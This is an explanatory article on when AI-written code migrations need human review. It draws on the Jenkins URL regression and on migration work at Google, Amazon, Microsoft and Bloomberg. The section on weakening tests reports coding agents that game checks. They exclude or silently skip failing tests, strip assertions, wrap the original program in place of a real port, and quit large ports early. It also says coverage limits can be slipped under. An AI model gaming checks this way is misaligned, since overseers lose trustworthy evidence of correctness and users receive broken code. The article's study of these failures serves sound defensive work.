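# Human review of AI-written code: which migrations can rely on automated checks and which code still needs a person

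## How a code change is checked before it reaches users

In code review, a person other than a change's author reads the change before it becomes part of a program, and can reject it. Software teams have long combined this with automatic checks that run in minutes and cost almost nothing. Coding agents, which are AI models that edit files, run commands and react to the results, produce changes faster than people can read them. Much of their output is code migration, which means changing existing code to a new language, language version, library or build system while keeping what it does. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that when engineers at Google used AI to move thousands of old test files to a newer testing library, the speed of human review became the bottleneck, and the team deliberately limited how many changes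 it generated each week. Whether automatic checks can take over some of that reading depends on what each check can detect.

### One small change, from edit to rollback

Java programs have traditionally turned text into a web address by writing `new URL(text)`. Java 20 deprecated that call, which means it still works but developers should stop using it. OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, recommends building a `URI` object and calling its `toURL()` method instead. The Jenkins project, which makes an open-source server that builds and tests other software automatically, opened a task to make this replacement in its own code and released the edit in October 2023. Teams now give this kind of chore to AI agents, though nothing suggests that an AI made this particular edit.

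An agent would search for every `new URL`, rewrite each one to use `URI`, and run the compiler and the tests. It would need to know that the two calls differ. In *RFR*, a discussion of the deprecation among OpenJDK developers, Bateman (2022) explained why they had not converted Java's own code at the same time. `URI` is strict and rejects bad input that `URL` may have handled differently, so each call needs separate care and perhaps different error handling.

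The compiler translates the source code and checks that its parts fit together. The new code passes because `toURL()` returns the same type of object as the old call. The compiler also requires the code to account for an exception (an error signal) that `new URI(text)` can raise. When the text lacks a protocol such as `https:`, however, the old call raises a `MalformedURLException`, while the new code raises an `IllegalArgumentException`, which Java allows code to ignore. The compiler therefore accepts a program that no longer handles this error.

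The test suite comes next. It runs the program automatically and compares its behaviour with what its developers expect. In *working around the deprecation of public URL constructors (JDK-8294241)*, Hillegas (2022) described making the same replacement in Apache Derby, a database written in Java. His tests failed in the backup code with the message "URI is not absolute". Bateman replied in the same thread that the method's specification calls for an exception in that case. Derby's tests caught this documented difference because they happened to exercise it, and tests cannot detect differences in behaviour that they don't exercise.

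Automated review examines the code without necessarily running it. A rule-based checker looks for patterns already known to be dangerous. For example, Error Prone, a checker for Java, has a rule about the outdated call `Class.newInstance`. According to its documentation, code that switches to the replacement must handle three new exceptions. A rule-based checker can find every instance of a pattern its rules cover, but it misses problems they don't cover. An AI reviewer can reason about code that no rule describes, and some teams also use adversarial review, in which a separate AI instance is told to look for reasons the change is wrong. However, AI reviewers can overlook real faults or report ones that don't exist.

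A human reviewer then reads the pull request, which is a proposed change that the project holds for checks and review before merging it. Reviewers bring knowledge that isn't in any of the files. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes a common case in which an agent's patch follows the prompt, matches the local style and passes the tests, but a subject-matter expert sees that it violates a policy nobody had written into the repository. However, a reviewer cannot run a large program in their head. The Jenkins edit replaced a discouraged call with the officially recommended one, and a reviewer reading a long list of such swaps has little reason to stop at the harmful one.

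Merging adds the change to the shared code. A project can block the merge until the required tests pass and a reviewer approves the change. The merge itself detects little beyond whether two people edited the same lines.

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first while operators watch for errors. This exposes the change to inputs that no tester thought of, and it works well for failures that are frequent and easy to notice. Jenkins users run the server on their own machines, so whoever upgrades first is effectively the first stage. According to a Jenkins bug report, one of them found that `install-plugin credentials`, which should fetch the plugin of that name, now failed with "URI is not absolute". This was a regression, a failure in something that worked before a change.

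The user did a rollback, returning the running system to its earlier version, 2.426, and the command worked again. A maintainer reproduced the fault, a colleague traced it to a pull request in version 2.428, and the project reverted that change for version 2.429. The fault had passed every earlier check but did minor damage. It lasted eight days, since Jenkins dates versions 2.428 and 2.429 to 16 and 24 October 2023.

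Rollback does not bring back stolen data or money sent to the wrong account, so the failure cost (the loss that remains after detection and rollback have recovered what they can) matters a lot in deciding who must look at a change. People can also only roll back a fault they have noticed. Jenkins' *Changelog for 2.429* also lists a fix for a missing description on a page of build parameters, a regression from version 2.179, 250 version numbers earlier. Feedback loop depth, the distance between a mistake and the first check that can catch it, can evidently be very long.

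### What decides whether an output is correct

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides a test into four parts: the input, the program, the output and the oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is correct. The review's running example is a function that returns whether a given year is a leap year. It returns false for 1900, which is correct because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The output doesn't contain this rule, so the oracle needs another source for it.

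*Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) follows an earlier survey in distinguishing three kinds of oracle, or ways to tell whether a program behaves correctly. A specified oracle comes from a written requirement. A derived oracle comes from another artefact, such as an older version of the program. An implicit oracle covers what would be wrong in nearly any program, such as a crash. New features mostly depend on written requirements, which tend to be incomplete, and somebody then has to decide what the correct behaviour is. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines a test's oracle as its expected result in a particular revision of the code. For practical purposes, the paper leaves the decision about what result is correct to the pull request's author, "person (or machine)". If the author is a coding agent, the same system writes the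 code and judges whether it behaves correctly.

A migration is in a much better position, because the old program already supplies the expected results. If the change should preserve behaviour, then

Oracle_new(t) = Oracle_old(t)

for every test t, and anyone can find the right-hand side by running the old version. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) proposes this for software whose correct output is hard to know for a randomly generated input: a test that passes a rule in version 1 should also pass it in version 2. It also proposes differential testing, which means giving the same input to two implementations and comparing their outputs. *Towards Automatic Generation of Amplified Regression Test Oracles* (2023) compares the program's state data as well, setting what the previous version recorded against the current version. And PANKTI, the tool in *Production Monitoring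 to Improve Test Suites*, turns observations of a program in production into tests. In none of these cases does a person have to work out the right answers one at a time, so a team can afford a great many tests.

Testing cannot prove that the two programs are the same, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically on all valid inputs. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) therefore uses a weaker standard, "equivalence modulo tests", under which two patches are equivalent if they produce the same passes and failures in the repository's test suite. For a migration, the corresponding evidence is that old(x) = new(x) for every x in the tested set T, but users need this to hold for every input they will supply.

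The Jenkins fault fits in that gap. These are the two ways of building an address, applied to three pieces of text:

| Text | `new URL(text)` | `new URI(text).toURL()` |
|---|---|---|
| A complete web address | Address object | Address object |
| The bare word `credentials` | `MalformedURLException` | `IllegalArgumentException` |
| A complete address containing a space | Address object | `URISyntaxException` |

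Suppose the suite tests `install-plugin` only with a complete web address. It passes both before and after the edit. The user, however, typed a bare word. Most likely the command first tried to read its argument as an address and, on receiving a `MalformedURLException`, looked for a plugin of that name. After the edit, it received a different exception and never looked for the plugin. Since the faulty version was released, presumably no test that could block the release used a bare name.

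Measuring coverage would not have helped much with the Jenkins change. A test with a complete address executes the changed line, so a plain list of executed lines would show it as covered. *ADAPT* (2026) presents a tool that writes tests for a pull request, runs them on the old and new versions, and lists the changed lines that its useful tests did not execute. That list is valuable for finding lines that nobody has tested at all.

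When agents write the missing tests, they can also take their expected results from the code being tested. If none of ADAPT's tests passes on the new version, the agent typically rereads the modified code or runs it again, then changes its assertions to match. This is defensible for a bug fix, where the old behaviour was wrong. In a migration, where the old behaviour should be preserved, the agent would record the `IllegalArgumentException` as the correct response to `credentials`, and the test would pass despite the regression and fail if someone fixed it.

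Agents often write tests after they have finished the code, which gives some reason to worry because there is little evidence that a test can catch a fault if it has never failed. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 5,439 patches in which agents had edited tests. In 52.0% of them, the agent wrote every surviving test after the last code edit that the task needed, and only 8.7% contained a record of a test failing before the fix and passing after it. Tests written late are not necessarily bad, though. Of 1,962 deliberately planted faults, the agents' tests caught 1,153 that the baseline tests had missed.

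Even a perfect comparison of the old and new programs can show only that behaviour changed, not whether the change is acceptable. The changed handling of the space in the third row of the table could be a regression, if users depend on such addresses, or it could be the stricter behaviour that OpenJDK wanted. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the same point about bug fixes, where differences from a reference version must still be judged against the stated requirements. It adds that a passing test suite can hide defects in the test machinery as well as in the patch.

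### Required behaviour and forbidden behaviour

Security-critical code is code whose defects an attacker can exploit, such as code that handles login, permissions, payments or the parsing of untrusted input. Testing is weaker there because a functional test checks that the program returns the right output for a particular input, while a security property rules out certain outcomes for every possible input. For the plugin command, the property might be that no address, however someone writes it, makes the server install a plugin from a host that the administrator does not trust. One counterexample disproves the property, but passing tests do not establish it unless there are few enough possible inputs to try them all.

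Tests built from users' past inputs cover much of what users will do next, because users mostly do what other users have done before. The gaps in these tests therefore matter less for ordinary faults than for security flaws, since an attacker looks for an input that nobody has tried.

Code that handles web addresses can pass its tests and still have a security flaw. OpenJDK's *Deprecate URL public constructors* says the constructors were deprecated partly because callers who failed to encode or decode parts of an address had sometimes created vulnerabilities. It also warns that some components "may be abused to construct misleading URLs". One such component is the user name, which comes before an @ sign and the real host, so an address can begin with the name of a trusted site but lead to a different one. A program that checks only the beginning of an address will accept such a URL, yet it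 will pass any tests that contain no misleading addresses.

Comparing a migrated program with the old one is a poor way to find security holes. If the old program has a hole, a faithful migration preserves it and the comparison reports success. If the two versions treat odd addresses differently, the migration may open a new hole at an input that was never recorded, so the comparison would miss it. Fuzzers help by running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs, and a formal proof can cover every input for a precisely stated property. But unless the forbidden outcome is as obvious as a crash, someone must first identify it, and that may be the hardest part of checking a business rule about who may withdraw money.

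### Four places for a person

People usually think of human review as a person approving every change, and Google's process for AI-made migrations has worked this way. People review the generated code as they would any other code and add missing tests for the changed lines. This gives someone who understands the surrounding code a chance to catch each defect. However, it also created the review bottleneck, and it loses much of its value if reviewers start to skim.

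A person can instead review and approve only a sample of the changes. If an agent has replaced the Java call in 50 places and one replacement is harmful, a reviewer who reads ten at random has an 80% chance of missing it. If ten of the 50 are harmful, the chance of missing them all is about 8%. Sampling is therefore fairly good at revealing a mistake the agent keeps making, but it is likely to miss a single dangerous line.

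Approving the process means reviewing the instructions, tools and checks that produce the changes. One good decision then improves thousands of edits. In a migration between two Java time libraries, Nikolov and colleagues warned the model in its prompt that one type, `Interval`, "is NOT a drop in replacement", and gave instructions for replacing it carefully. A similar warning about bare words and exceptions might have prevented the Jenkins fault. However, a mistake in the process can affect just as many edits, and an agent may not follow its instructions at every site.

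Finally, a person can decide whether to release the change, how many users get it first, and when to stop the rollout. This person sees test results and error rates rather than individual lines of code. That may be enough when faults show up quickly and a rollback repairs them, but it offers little protection against a permission-check flaw that doesn't fail tests or raise error rates.

Teams can combine these checks, and Google's team combines several. Companies have now run enough migrations with AI, and had enough failures in code that guards money or access, to ask more precisely when AI-written code needs human review. They can ask when the evidence from compilers, tests and AI reviewers is strong enough that nobody has to read each change, and in which code a single missed defect would do so much harm that a person still has to read it.

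## Java upgrades at Amazon and identifier changes at Google

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote in August 2024 that upgrading an application to Java 17 had typically taken 50 developer-days but now took a few hours with the company's AI tool. He said Amazon had upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months. The tool, which Amazon sells as part of Amazon Q Developer, moves programs from older versions such as Java 8. It updates libraries, replaces calls that newer versions of Java have removed, builds the project, runs the project's own unit tests and tries to fix whatever fails. A developer then reviews the result. According to Jassy, developers shipped 79% of the generated changes without further edits.

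All of these figures are the company's own. The 79% measures only what reviewers accepted, as do the merge rates from Bloomberg's campaigns, and a reviewer who skims will accept a great deal. Jassy did not say how many faults surfaced after release. People may also have done more than approve finished work, because Nikolov and colleagues describe research on Amazon's product in which developers could correct the model's edits at intermediate steps.

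Google has published far more detail about a different kind of migration, including how often people had to correct the model.

### Identifiers that outgrow 32 bits

Google's advertising business numbered its users, merchants and campaigns with signed 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and it was going to run out of them sooner than it had expected. Adding one to the largest value typically produces a negative number, which could cause outages. The remedy is to store each identifier (ID) in 64 bits. Changing the definition takes one line, but any of the business's more than 500 million lines of code that copies, compares or stores an ID may need to change too.

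Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, illustrate the difficulty with an invented toy shop. The shop's code is meant to treat a toy as recent if the first bit of its ID is 1, which it checks by shifting the ID 31 places and comparing the result with 1. When IDs grow from 32 to 64 bits, the shift must change to 63 places. But the function that does the shifting already accepts 64-bit numbers, so the program compiles even if nobody makes that change. Every ID from 2,147,483,648 to 4,294,967,295 would then wrongly count as recent.

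Google's developers once spent about two years migrating a single ID by hand, searching the code for names like `getToyId`. The newer system starts from the ID's definition and uses Kythe, Google's index of its own code, to find every reference to it, then every reference to those references, up to five steps away. The search is deliberately too broad, but it can still miss code more than five steps away.

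Fixed rules then sort the search results. A test that sets the ID to −5 certainly needs migrating, because −5 fits in 32 bits and the test therefore can't show whether larger IDs work. A line that only declares a method is irrelevant. If a line uses the ID but the rules can't classify it, the system treats it as relevant and passes it to the model along with the lines that certainly need migrating. A developer reviews anything left over, and the system applies the developer's decision on its next nightly run.

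The model is a version of Gemini that Google trained further on its own code. It receives the whole file, the suggested lines and a short instruction, which for Java tells it to make the ID a `long` (Java's 64-bit integer), update the references, and use values above 10,000,000,000 in the tests. It can edit any line in the file. The system makes three attempts at each file and picks at random among the successful ones. Each edited file must pass six checks, which run from the cheapest to the most expensive:

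1. The model returned a complete answer.
2. It changed more than the whitespace.
3. The file still parses, and its structure differs from the original's.
4. The model, shown both versions, agrees that the change was necessary.
5. The code builds.
6. The regression tests pass.

A file that fails any check goes to a developer to change by hand. Only the tests provide much evidence about behaviour, and that evidence is weaker than usual here because the model has just edited them. The edit is legitimate, since a test with small IDs can't show that large ones work. But the prescribed values would not catch the forgotten 31 in the toy shop code. An ID of 10,000,000,001, shifted 31 places, gives 4. The code compares that with 1 and correctly reports that the toy is not recent, so the test passes. A test with an ID of three billion would have exposed the fault.

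After the checks, one of the developers running the migration inspected every change and corrected it where necessary, and then the team that owned the code reviewed it. Nikolov and colleagues report that in most cases on this project, the developer had to revert at least some of the model's edits because they were wrong or unnecessary, even though they had passed the unit tests.

Ziftci and colleagues followed the work for twelve months, in which three developers migrated 39 IDs through 595 code changes:

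| Who wrote the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 214 | 35.97% |
| The model, then a developer | 229 | 38.48% |
| A developer alone | 152 | 25.55% |

The study's headline figure of 74.45% of changes generated by the model combines the top two rows. Developers therefore altered just over half of the 443 changes that the model had started. The study doesn't separate corrections of real faults from matters of taste, so this share is not an error rate, but the process was far from ready to run without human review. Measured by the number of characters that had to change, the model made 69.46% of the edits (64,996 of 93,574).

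The developers estimated that the system halved the time a migration took. I am more confident that it saved time than that it saved half, because nobody timed the work, there was no control group, and the developers had helped shape the tool through their feedback. They were also comparing it with earlier migrations that had relied on a much cruder search, so some of the saving may come from Kythe and the automatic checks rather than from the model.

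Review remained a large job, with the 595 changes going to 306 reviewers in 149 teams. Two of the 39 IDs were used so widely across Google's systems that the teams released those changes slowly and watched for problems. The migration system did not help with this step.

### When the tests themselves have to change

The model had to edit some tests for the ID migration, and in other migrations at Google the tests themselves were migrated. Nikolov and colleagues used the same toolkit to move 5,359 test files from JUnit 3, an old testing library for Java, to JUnit 4. The work took three months and changed more than 149,000 lines, and about 87% of the AI-generated code was committed unaltered. The toolkit rebuilt the files, ran the new tests and sent failures back to the model.

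A passing result means less here, because a rewritten test can pass simply by checking less. For example, one of the migrated tests confirms that a bad setting raises an exception. The old version contained a line that made the test fail if no exception was raised. If the model had dropped that line without adding an equivalent check, the new test would have passed whether or not the program worked. One way to guard against this is to plant a fault in the program and confirm that the old and new tests both catch it, but the account mentions no such step. The migration relied on reviewers to catch these errors, and their review limited how fast it could go.

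Some correct migrations require deleting tests, so a blanket rule that agents must never delete them would block those migrations. Google runs thousands of experiments in its products, each controlled by a flag in the code, and old flags remain after the experiments end. Removing a flag means deleting the code that can no longer run and the tests for settings that can no longer occur. The model handled the clear cases well but had trouble with tests that covered several flags at once. For those, the team relied on a failing test to prompt a repair or on the reviewer to finish the change.

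Google's most recent project, which has an unusually strong check, moves machine-learning models from TensorFlow, an older software framework, to JAX, a newer one. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (2026) estimates that moving Google's thousands of models by hand would take hundreds of expert engineering years. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) describes the system, in which a planning agent maps the dependencies between parts of a model, an orchestrating agent groups the work into manageable pieces, and a coding agent writes each piece, builds it and runs its tests.

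The system then compares each old layer of the model with its replacement. Instead of relying on recorded inputs, it searches for the input x that makes

|old(x) − new(x)|

as large as possible. It does this by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly nudging the input in whichever direction increases the disagreement. This can reach inputs that nobody thought to try. It works because the layers do arithmetic on numbers, so small nudges usually have gradual effects. Nothing comparable would lead a search from a complete web address to the bare word `credentials` that broke the Jenkins command.

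Rogers and Ranganathan overstate the result when they say that the search mathematically verifies equivalence. Gradient ascent can stop at a small peak and miss a higher one, so a low maximum shows only that the search found no large error. The system also has an AI judge score the new code against a checklist for missing logic. Rogers and Ranganathan claim a speedup of 6.4 to 8 times over manual work on complex YouTube models. This is Google's own figure, published on the site where it sells its AI services, and it is unclear from the post whether it includes the expert human review that follows.

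### How far agents get alone

People reviewed the changes in all of these projects. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, give some idea of what happens without that review. *MigrationBench* (2025) collects Java 8 repositories for upgrade to later versions. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) has a similar task but uses projects with enough tests to make a pass meaningful. *JMigBench* (Amin, Fei and colleagues, 2026) covers the migration of single functions from Java 8 to Java 11. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests porting a whole program to another language, as Bun's developers did when they moved from Zig to Rust.

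| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MigrationBench* | 5,102 repositories, with a selected subset of 300 | The project passes its build checks on the new version, keeps its list of test methods and has no fewer test cases | 71.67% of the subset, or 53.33% if libraries must be updated too (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) |
| FreshBrew, May and colleagues | 228 projects | The project compiles, passes its original tests and loses no more than 5 points of test coverage | 52.3% to Java 17 and 49.8% to Java 21 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
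| JMigBench, Amin and colleagues | 45 pairs of functions | The output resembles a reference answer and contains no deprecated terms | 11.11% identical to the reference, 31.82% of deprecated terms removed (Codestral) |
| RepoMod-Bench, Li and colleagues | 21 programs with 11,616 tests | Share of hidden tests passed | 48.2% on average (Claude Code with Opus 4.5) |

These results all come from models released in 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The rows also can't be ranked against each other, because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. May and colleagues began with popular projects and found 6,554 that built and passed their tests on Java 8. Of those, 4,808 also built unchanged on Java 17, and the benchmark leaves them out. So nearly three quarters of the working projects had no build failure to fix, and the 52.3% describes a selection from the harder remainder. OpenRewrite,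 a tool that applies fixed rules, succeeded on 7.0% of the same 228 projects and got 54.4% to compile. That is roughly what its makers intend, since it is meant to save developers time rather than finish the migration.

JMigBench provides the least evidence about whether a migration works, because Amin and colleagues neither compiled nor ran the output. They first gathered 150 real functions but found many false matches, such as the search term `ORB` inside the word "forbidden", so they built 45 replacement pairs with help from ChatGPT. On their similarity measure, the model's output scored 0.63 out of 1 and the untouched Java 8 code scored 0.62, so the measure barely distinguishes a migration from no change. In one output, the model replaced `Arrays.asList` with `List.of`, which produces a list that the program can't modify. The edit was harmless because nothing in the function modified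 the list later. If later code did modify the list, the same edit would compile but fail when the program ran. A reader who saw only the changed line could not tell the two cases apart.

Li and colleagues, who work at the code-modernisation company Modelcode AI, found in RepoMod-Bench that program size mattered more than anything else they measured. Averaged over four agents, ports of programs under 10,000 lines passed 91.3% of the tests, and ports of programs over 50,000 lines passed 15.3%. The agents often stopped early on the large programs, and one turned a 122,000-line website generator into 1,059 lines. Even so, three of the four agents always produced a program that compiled, and the fourth did so in 95.2% of cases. A successful build is therefore almost no evidence that a port to another language is complete.

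A low pass rate can also make a port look worse than it is. In one port of a tool that counts lines of code, a single off-by-one error, which a person might fix in minutes, made 96% of the tests fail. Islam, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *MIGRATELIB*, measured how much work was left for a person after their tool swapped one Python library for another. The tool, which used the older model GPT-4o, completed 32% of 717 swaps with every previously passing test still passing. The researchers then tried to finish 43 of the incomplete swaps by hand and succeeded with 24, writing about 27% of the necessary changes themselves.

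Whether a person must read the code depends on how many of the migrations that pass their tests are wrong, not on how many fail. A migration that fails its tests does no harm to users, because the team sees the failure and doesn't merge it. An agent that succeeds half the time and fails openly the other half would therefore be quite safe to run without human review, while one that passes 95% of the time by disabling awkward tests would not.

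### Passing by weakening the tests

An agent told to get a build to pass can either fix the program or delete whatever is failing. Researchers call the latter reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the task it is meant to measure.

May and colleagues describe several examples. In a project called DaisyDiff, two tests failed on Java 17, and the build passed after the agent edited the build settings to exclude them. In another project, a test depended on an internal detail of Java 8, and the build passed after the agent added code that silently skipped the test on newer versions.

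In a third case, which involved no tampering, a component that tracked order shipments failed to load after an upgrade. The program caught the error, logged it and carried on, so the test passed. The agent accepted the result and stopped. Comparing test results from before and after the upgrade would not have revealed that a piece of business logic no longer worked.

The benchmark guards against reward hacking by measuring test coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. If an agent disables a test, the lines that only that test reached no longer run, and coverage falls. Coverage can also fall if the agent deletes a troublesome part of the program along with its tests. To decide how large a drop to allow, May and colleagues examined 50 migration attempts by hand. They set the limit at 5 percentage points because legitimate rewrites lowered coverage by less than 2.5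 points, and every drop of more than 5 points came from reward hacking.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 79.8% of projects compiled on Java 17 and 63.2% passed the tests, but only 52.3% also kept their coverage. A team that merged on passing tests alone would therefore have accepted migrations that failed on coverage, about one in six of those that passed the tests. With GPT-4.1, the share fell from 55.7% to 47.1% when coverage was also required.

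The true number of false passes is probably higher. May and colleagues say that many cases of reward hacking fall below the 5-point limit, where coverage alone can't distinguish them from honest work. In a program of 10,000 lines, an agent could disable the only tests that reach 400 of them and stay within the limit. An agent that keeps a test's calls but removes its assertions, the statements that compare results with expected values, doesn't lower coverage at all. *MigrationBench* checks the list of test methods and the number of test cases, which would catch deleted tests but not removed assertions. Both checks are useful, and a team could easily run them together, but neither replaces reviewing the agent's changes to the test files.

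In RepoMod-Bench, Li and colleagues hide the tests so that an agent can't edit them, but this didn't prevent shortcuts. In a preliminary trial on ten programs, one agent passed 99.5% of the hidden tests but translated only three of the programs. For five others it wrote a thin wrapper that ran the original program, and for the remaining two it used an outside library or copied in an existing project. A wrapper can pass because it behaves like the original program, and tests of behaviour can't detect that the old code, which the port was meant to replace, is still there. Li and colleagues responded by forbidding such shortcuts in the instructions. Deleting the original program before running the tests would expose a wrapper more reliably.

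### Acceptance tests that the agents may not touch

Even an honest agent that misreads the old program can build the same misreading into both the new code and the new tests. In *CodeMeepo*, Habibi, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft designed a porting system around this problem. They distinguish the tests that the agents write from an acceptance suite that somebody else finalized before the migration began. Agents can pass their own tests by improving the program or by weakening the tests, but as long as the acceptance suite stays unchanged, they can pass it only by improving the program. The agents' own tests help them locate faults but don't count towards acceptance.

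Eight agent roles share the work. A translating agent writes the code one slice of functionality at a time. A validating agent runs the acceptance tests for that slice and all earlier ones, then reports the failures and their likely causes. The translating agent gets this report but not the tests' source code, which makes it harder to write code that fits only the tests. Error messages may still reveal some expected values. Ordinary software, not an agent, determines when the work may stop.

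The system enforces which tools each agent may use, but it only instructs agents not to edit the acceptance tests. For the published scores, Habibi and colleagues therefore copied each finished program into a fresh directory with an untouched copy of the tests and ran them there, so editing the tests would not have raised an agent's score. Any team can do the same before a merge by restoring the test files from the last version that a person approved. This is harder in migrations like Google's, where some tests have to change. There, a person could at least read the test edits, even if nobody reads the rest of the changes.

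CodeMeepo passed 1,334 of 1,348 tests across nine ports. ReCodeAgent, the strongest rival system, passed 1,129 with the same underlying model, in a version built by Habibi and colleagues. But CodeMeepo's agents had worked against the same test suites used for scoring, so the result shows that the system is good at satisfying a suite it is given. It is weaker evidence about behaviour the suite doesn't cover.

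To look for such behaviour, another agent compares the old and new programs part by part and lists whatever is missing. In the hardest of the nine ports, the system rewrote a 15,554-line Python program in Rust. The program manages the optical modules in network switches. The agent found four behaviours that no acceptance test exercised, including the program's command-line options and a rule that it must wait at start-up until the switch's ports are configured. The system added all four to the Rust version. An AI judge can also miss things, and Habibi and colleagues call its report a fallible assessment.

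Much of the human effort in this port went into the acceptance suite. Habibi and colleagues wrote 105 tests that run the program on a virtual switch, plug and unplug simulated modules, inject faults and compare the published data with the original program's. They also ran an earlier version of the suite on a fake program that only wrote placeholder data, and the fake program failed every test that depended on the real program.

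## Two migration campaigns at Bloomberg

Bloomberg, which sells financial data and software, also kept its AI model from judging its own work in two migrations aimed at thousands of live projects. *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes both. One moved C++ projects from an in-house build system to CMake, a widely used open-source alternative. A build system turns source files into a working program. The other migration updated the packaging of Python projects, the files an installer reads to find a program's name and the libraries it needs.

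The same team ran both campaigns with the same kind of pipeline. The C++ migration had about 6,700 candidate repositories and the Python one had 1,900. Bloomberg's repositories belong to many separate teams, so the central team could only open a pull request in each one and wait, whereas Google can update all the affected code in a single change. The owners merged about a third of the C++ changes and a tenth of the Python ones.

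### The model generates but never verifies

The pipeline works in five stages. It classifies a repository into an archetype, a group of projects that need much the same treatment. It then fills in that archetype's prompt template with facts it has collected about the repository. The model carries out the migration, and checks validate the result. If a check fails, the model tries to repair the fault. Once the checks pass, the model writes the pull request description.

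Deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, does everything except migrating, repairing and describing. The Python tool has about 4,300 lines of this code and only 230 lines that deal with the model, plus about 3,600 lines of prompt templates and reference documents. For one C++ archetype, the old build files were regular enough that the pipeline didn't need the model.

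The pipeline can also stop without opening a pull request. It opened one for 77 of 96 tasks in the simplest Python archetype, and for 105 of 186 and 30 of 55 in two harder ones. In most of the remaining tasks, it stopped by design because it had found something it could not migrate safely, such as several packages in one repository. The poor reception of the Python changes by their owners is more striking because the pipeline had already filtered out these cases.

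During the six-month study, the team moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. It had spent weeks writing code to identify which libraries a program imports, because earlier models did this unreliably. The newer model made much of that code less important. Corchero and colleagues concluded that a team should "expand the LLM's role in content generation but not in verification". They never handed a validation rule to the model, because an undetected error at this scale could harm hundreds of repositories.

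A badly written deterministic check can also let the same error into hundreds of repositories. But an engineer can read the check, reproduce its mistake and fix it once, whereas a model's result may change from one run or version to the next. The rule is sensible, though the team didn't test it against an alternative.

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes an AI judge that compares each proposed change with the original prompt after the formatting, build and test checks have run. The judge vetoes about a quarter of the agent's sessions, most often because the agent has gone beyond its instructions. After a veto, the agent corrects itself about half the time. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge systematically, so nobody knows how many of its vetoes are right.

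These two policies conflict less than they seem to. A judge that can only block changes that have already passed every other check cannot let extra faults through, although its mistakes waste work. It may also detect that an agent has disabled an unreliable test, which is one reason Spotify added it. Bloomberg's rule guards against the danger of replacing a build or a test with a model's judgment.

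### A C++ error that the build catches

The two campaigns differed in how much the checks could verify before a pull request opened. Corchero and colleagues explain this difference in terms of feedback loop depth. A loop is shallow if a check can catch an error soon after the model makes it, and deep if the error can go undetected until deployment.

The C++ loop was shallow. The pipeline checked that the model's output had the required structure, compiled the migrated project and ran its unit tests, all before the owners saw anything. Suppose that a pricing program has two source files, `main.cpp` and `rates.cpp`, and that the model leaves out `rates.cpp` when it extracts the list of files from the old build description. The error then meets these checks in turn:

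1. The structure check passes, because a list containing one file name is still a valid list.
2. The compiler accepts `main.cpp`, because another file declares that a function named `getRate` exists somewhere.
3. The linker, which joins the compiled pieces into a program, cannot find `getRate` and stops with an error that names it.

The pipeline passes the message to the model, which adds the missing file, and the build runs again. The owners never see the mistake.

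Other extraction errors would not stop the program from building. Suppose the old build description also set an option that turns on a rounding rule, and the model leaves that option out. The program would then compile without the rounding code and give slightly different prices. Only a unit test that checks a rounded price would catch this.

Corchero and colleagues call successful compilation a strong proxy for correctness in this migration. That is fair for missing files and libraries, but detecting lost settings depends on each project's tests. A team could catch many of these lost settings by comparing the commands that the old and new build systems send to the compiler. The old build's commands would serve as the reference, so a missing option would show up as a difference even in a project with no tests.

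### A Python error that waits for a user

In the Python campaign, the pipeline ran only packaging checks and smoke checks, which are quick tests for obvious failures. It did not run the projects' own tests. Python also has no linking step to catch missing functions before the code runs, because it looks up most names only when it reaches the line that uses them.

A wrong library name in a packaging file can cause the wrong software to be installed. For example, a program that uses the PyJWT library to create login tokens refers to it as `jwt` in its code, but its packaging files must use the installer's name for it, PyJWT. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* explains that these names match only by convention, and warns that installing whatever shares the name in the code "may install an unintended, and potentially even malicious package". *PEP 794*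 (Cannon, 2025), a proposal to record the names in each library's metadata, points out that tools have had no clean and accurate way to get from one name to the other.

If the model reads `import jwt` and lists `jwt` as the library to install, the change can get through every early step:

1. The build tool copies the name into the package without running the program.
2. The installer looks for a library called `jwt`, finds a different one with that name and installs it.
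3. A smoke check starts the program, and `import jwt` succeeds because the wrong library also answers to that name.
4. A user logs in, the program calls `jwt.encode`, and Python raises an error because the wrong library has no such function.

In *jwt has no attribute encode during deployment on render*, a post on the forum of the hosting company Render, a developer reported this error at the line that creates a token. The program had worked on the developer's own machine but failed once deployed. The reply suggested checking whether the two libraries had been mixed up, but the post doesn't establish that this was the cause, and nothing suggests that an AI was involved.

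A unit test that creates a token would have stopped the invented fault before the pull request opened. One Bloomberg developer complained that a packaging change had broken some unit tests and that the bot should have run them first. The team now plans to run unit tests first. The Python loop was therefore deeper than the migration alone required, because the team had chosen a pipeline that didn't run these tests.

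Some packaging errors do depend on the production environment. Bloomberg's clusters (groups of servers that work together) run different versions of the same libraries, so a version range that works on one cluster can fail on another. To make some of this information available earlier, the team gave its pipeline production records: start-up logs, traces of which modules programs had used, and the library versions on each cluster. The pipeline had previously read only source code. It had treated libraries used only in tests as essential and overlooked plugins that programs load while running. In the token example, a record of the libraries installed in production should list PyJWT and show that the name was wrong.

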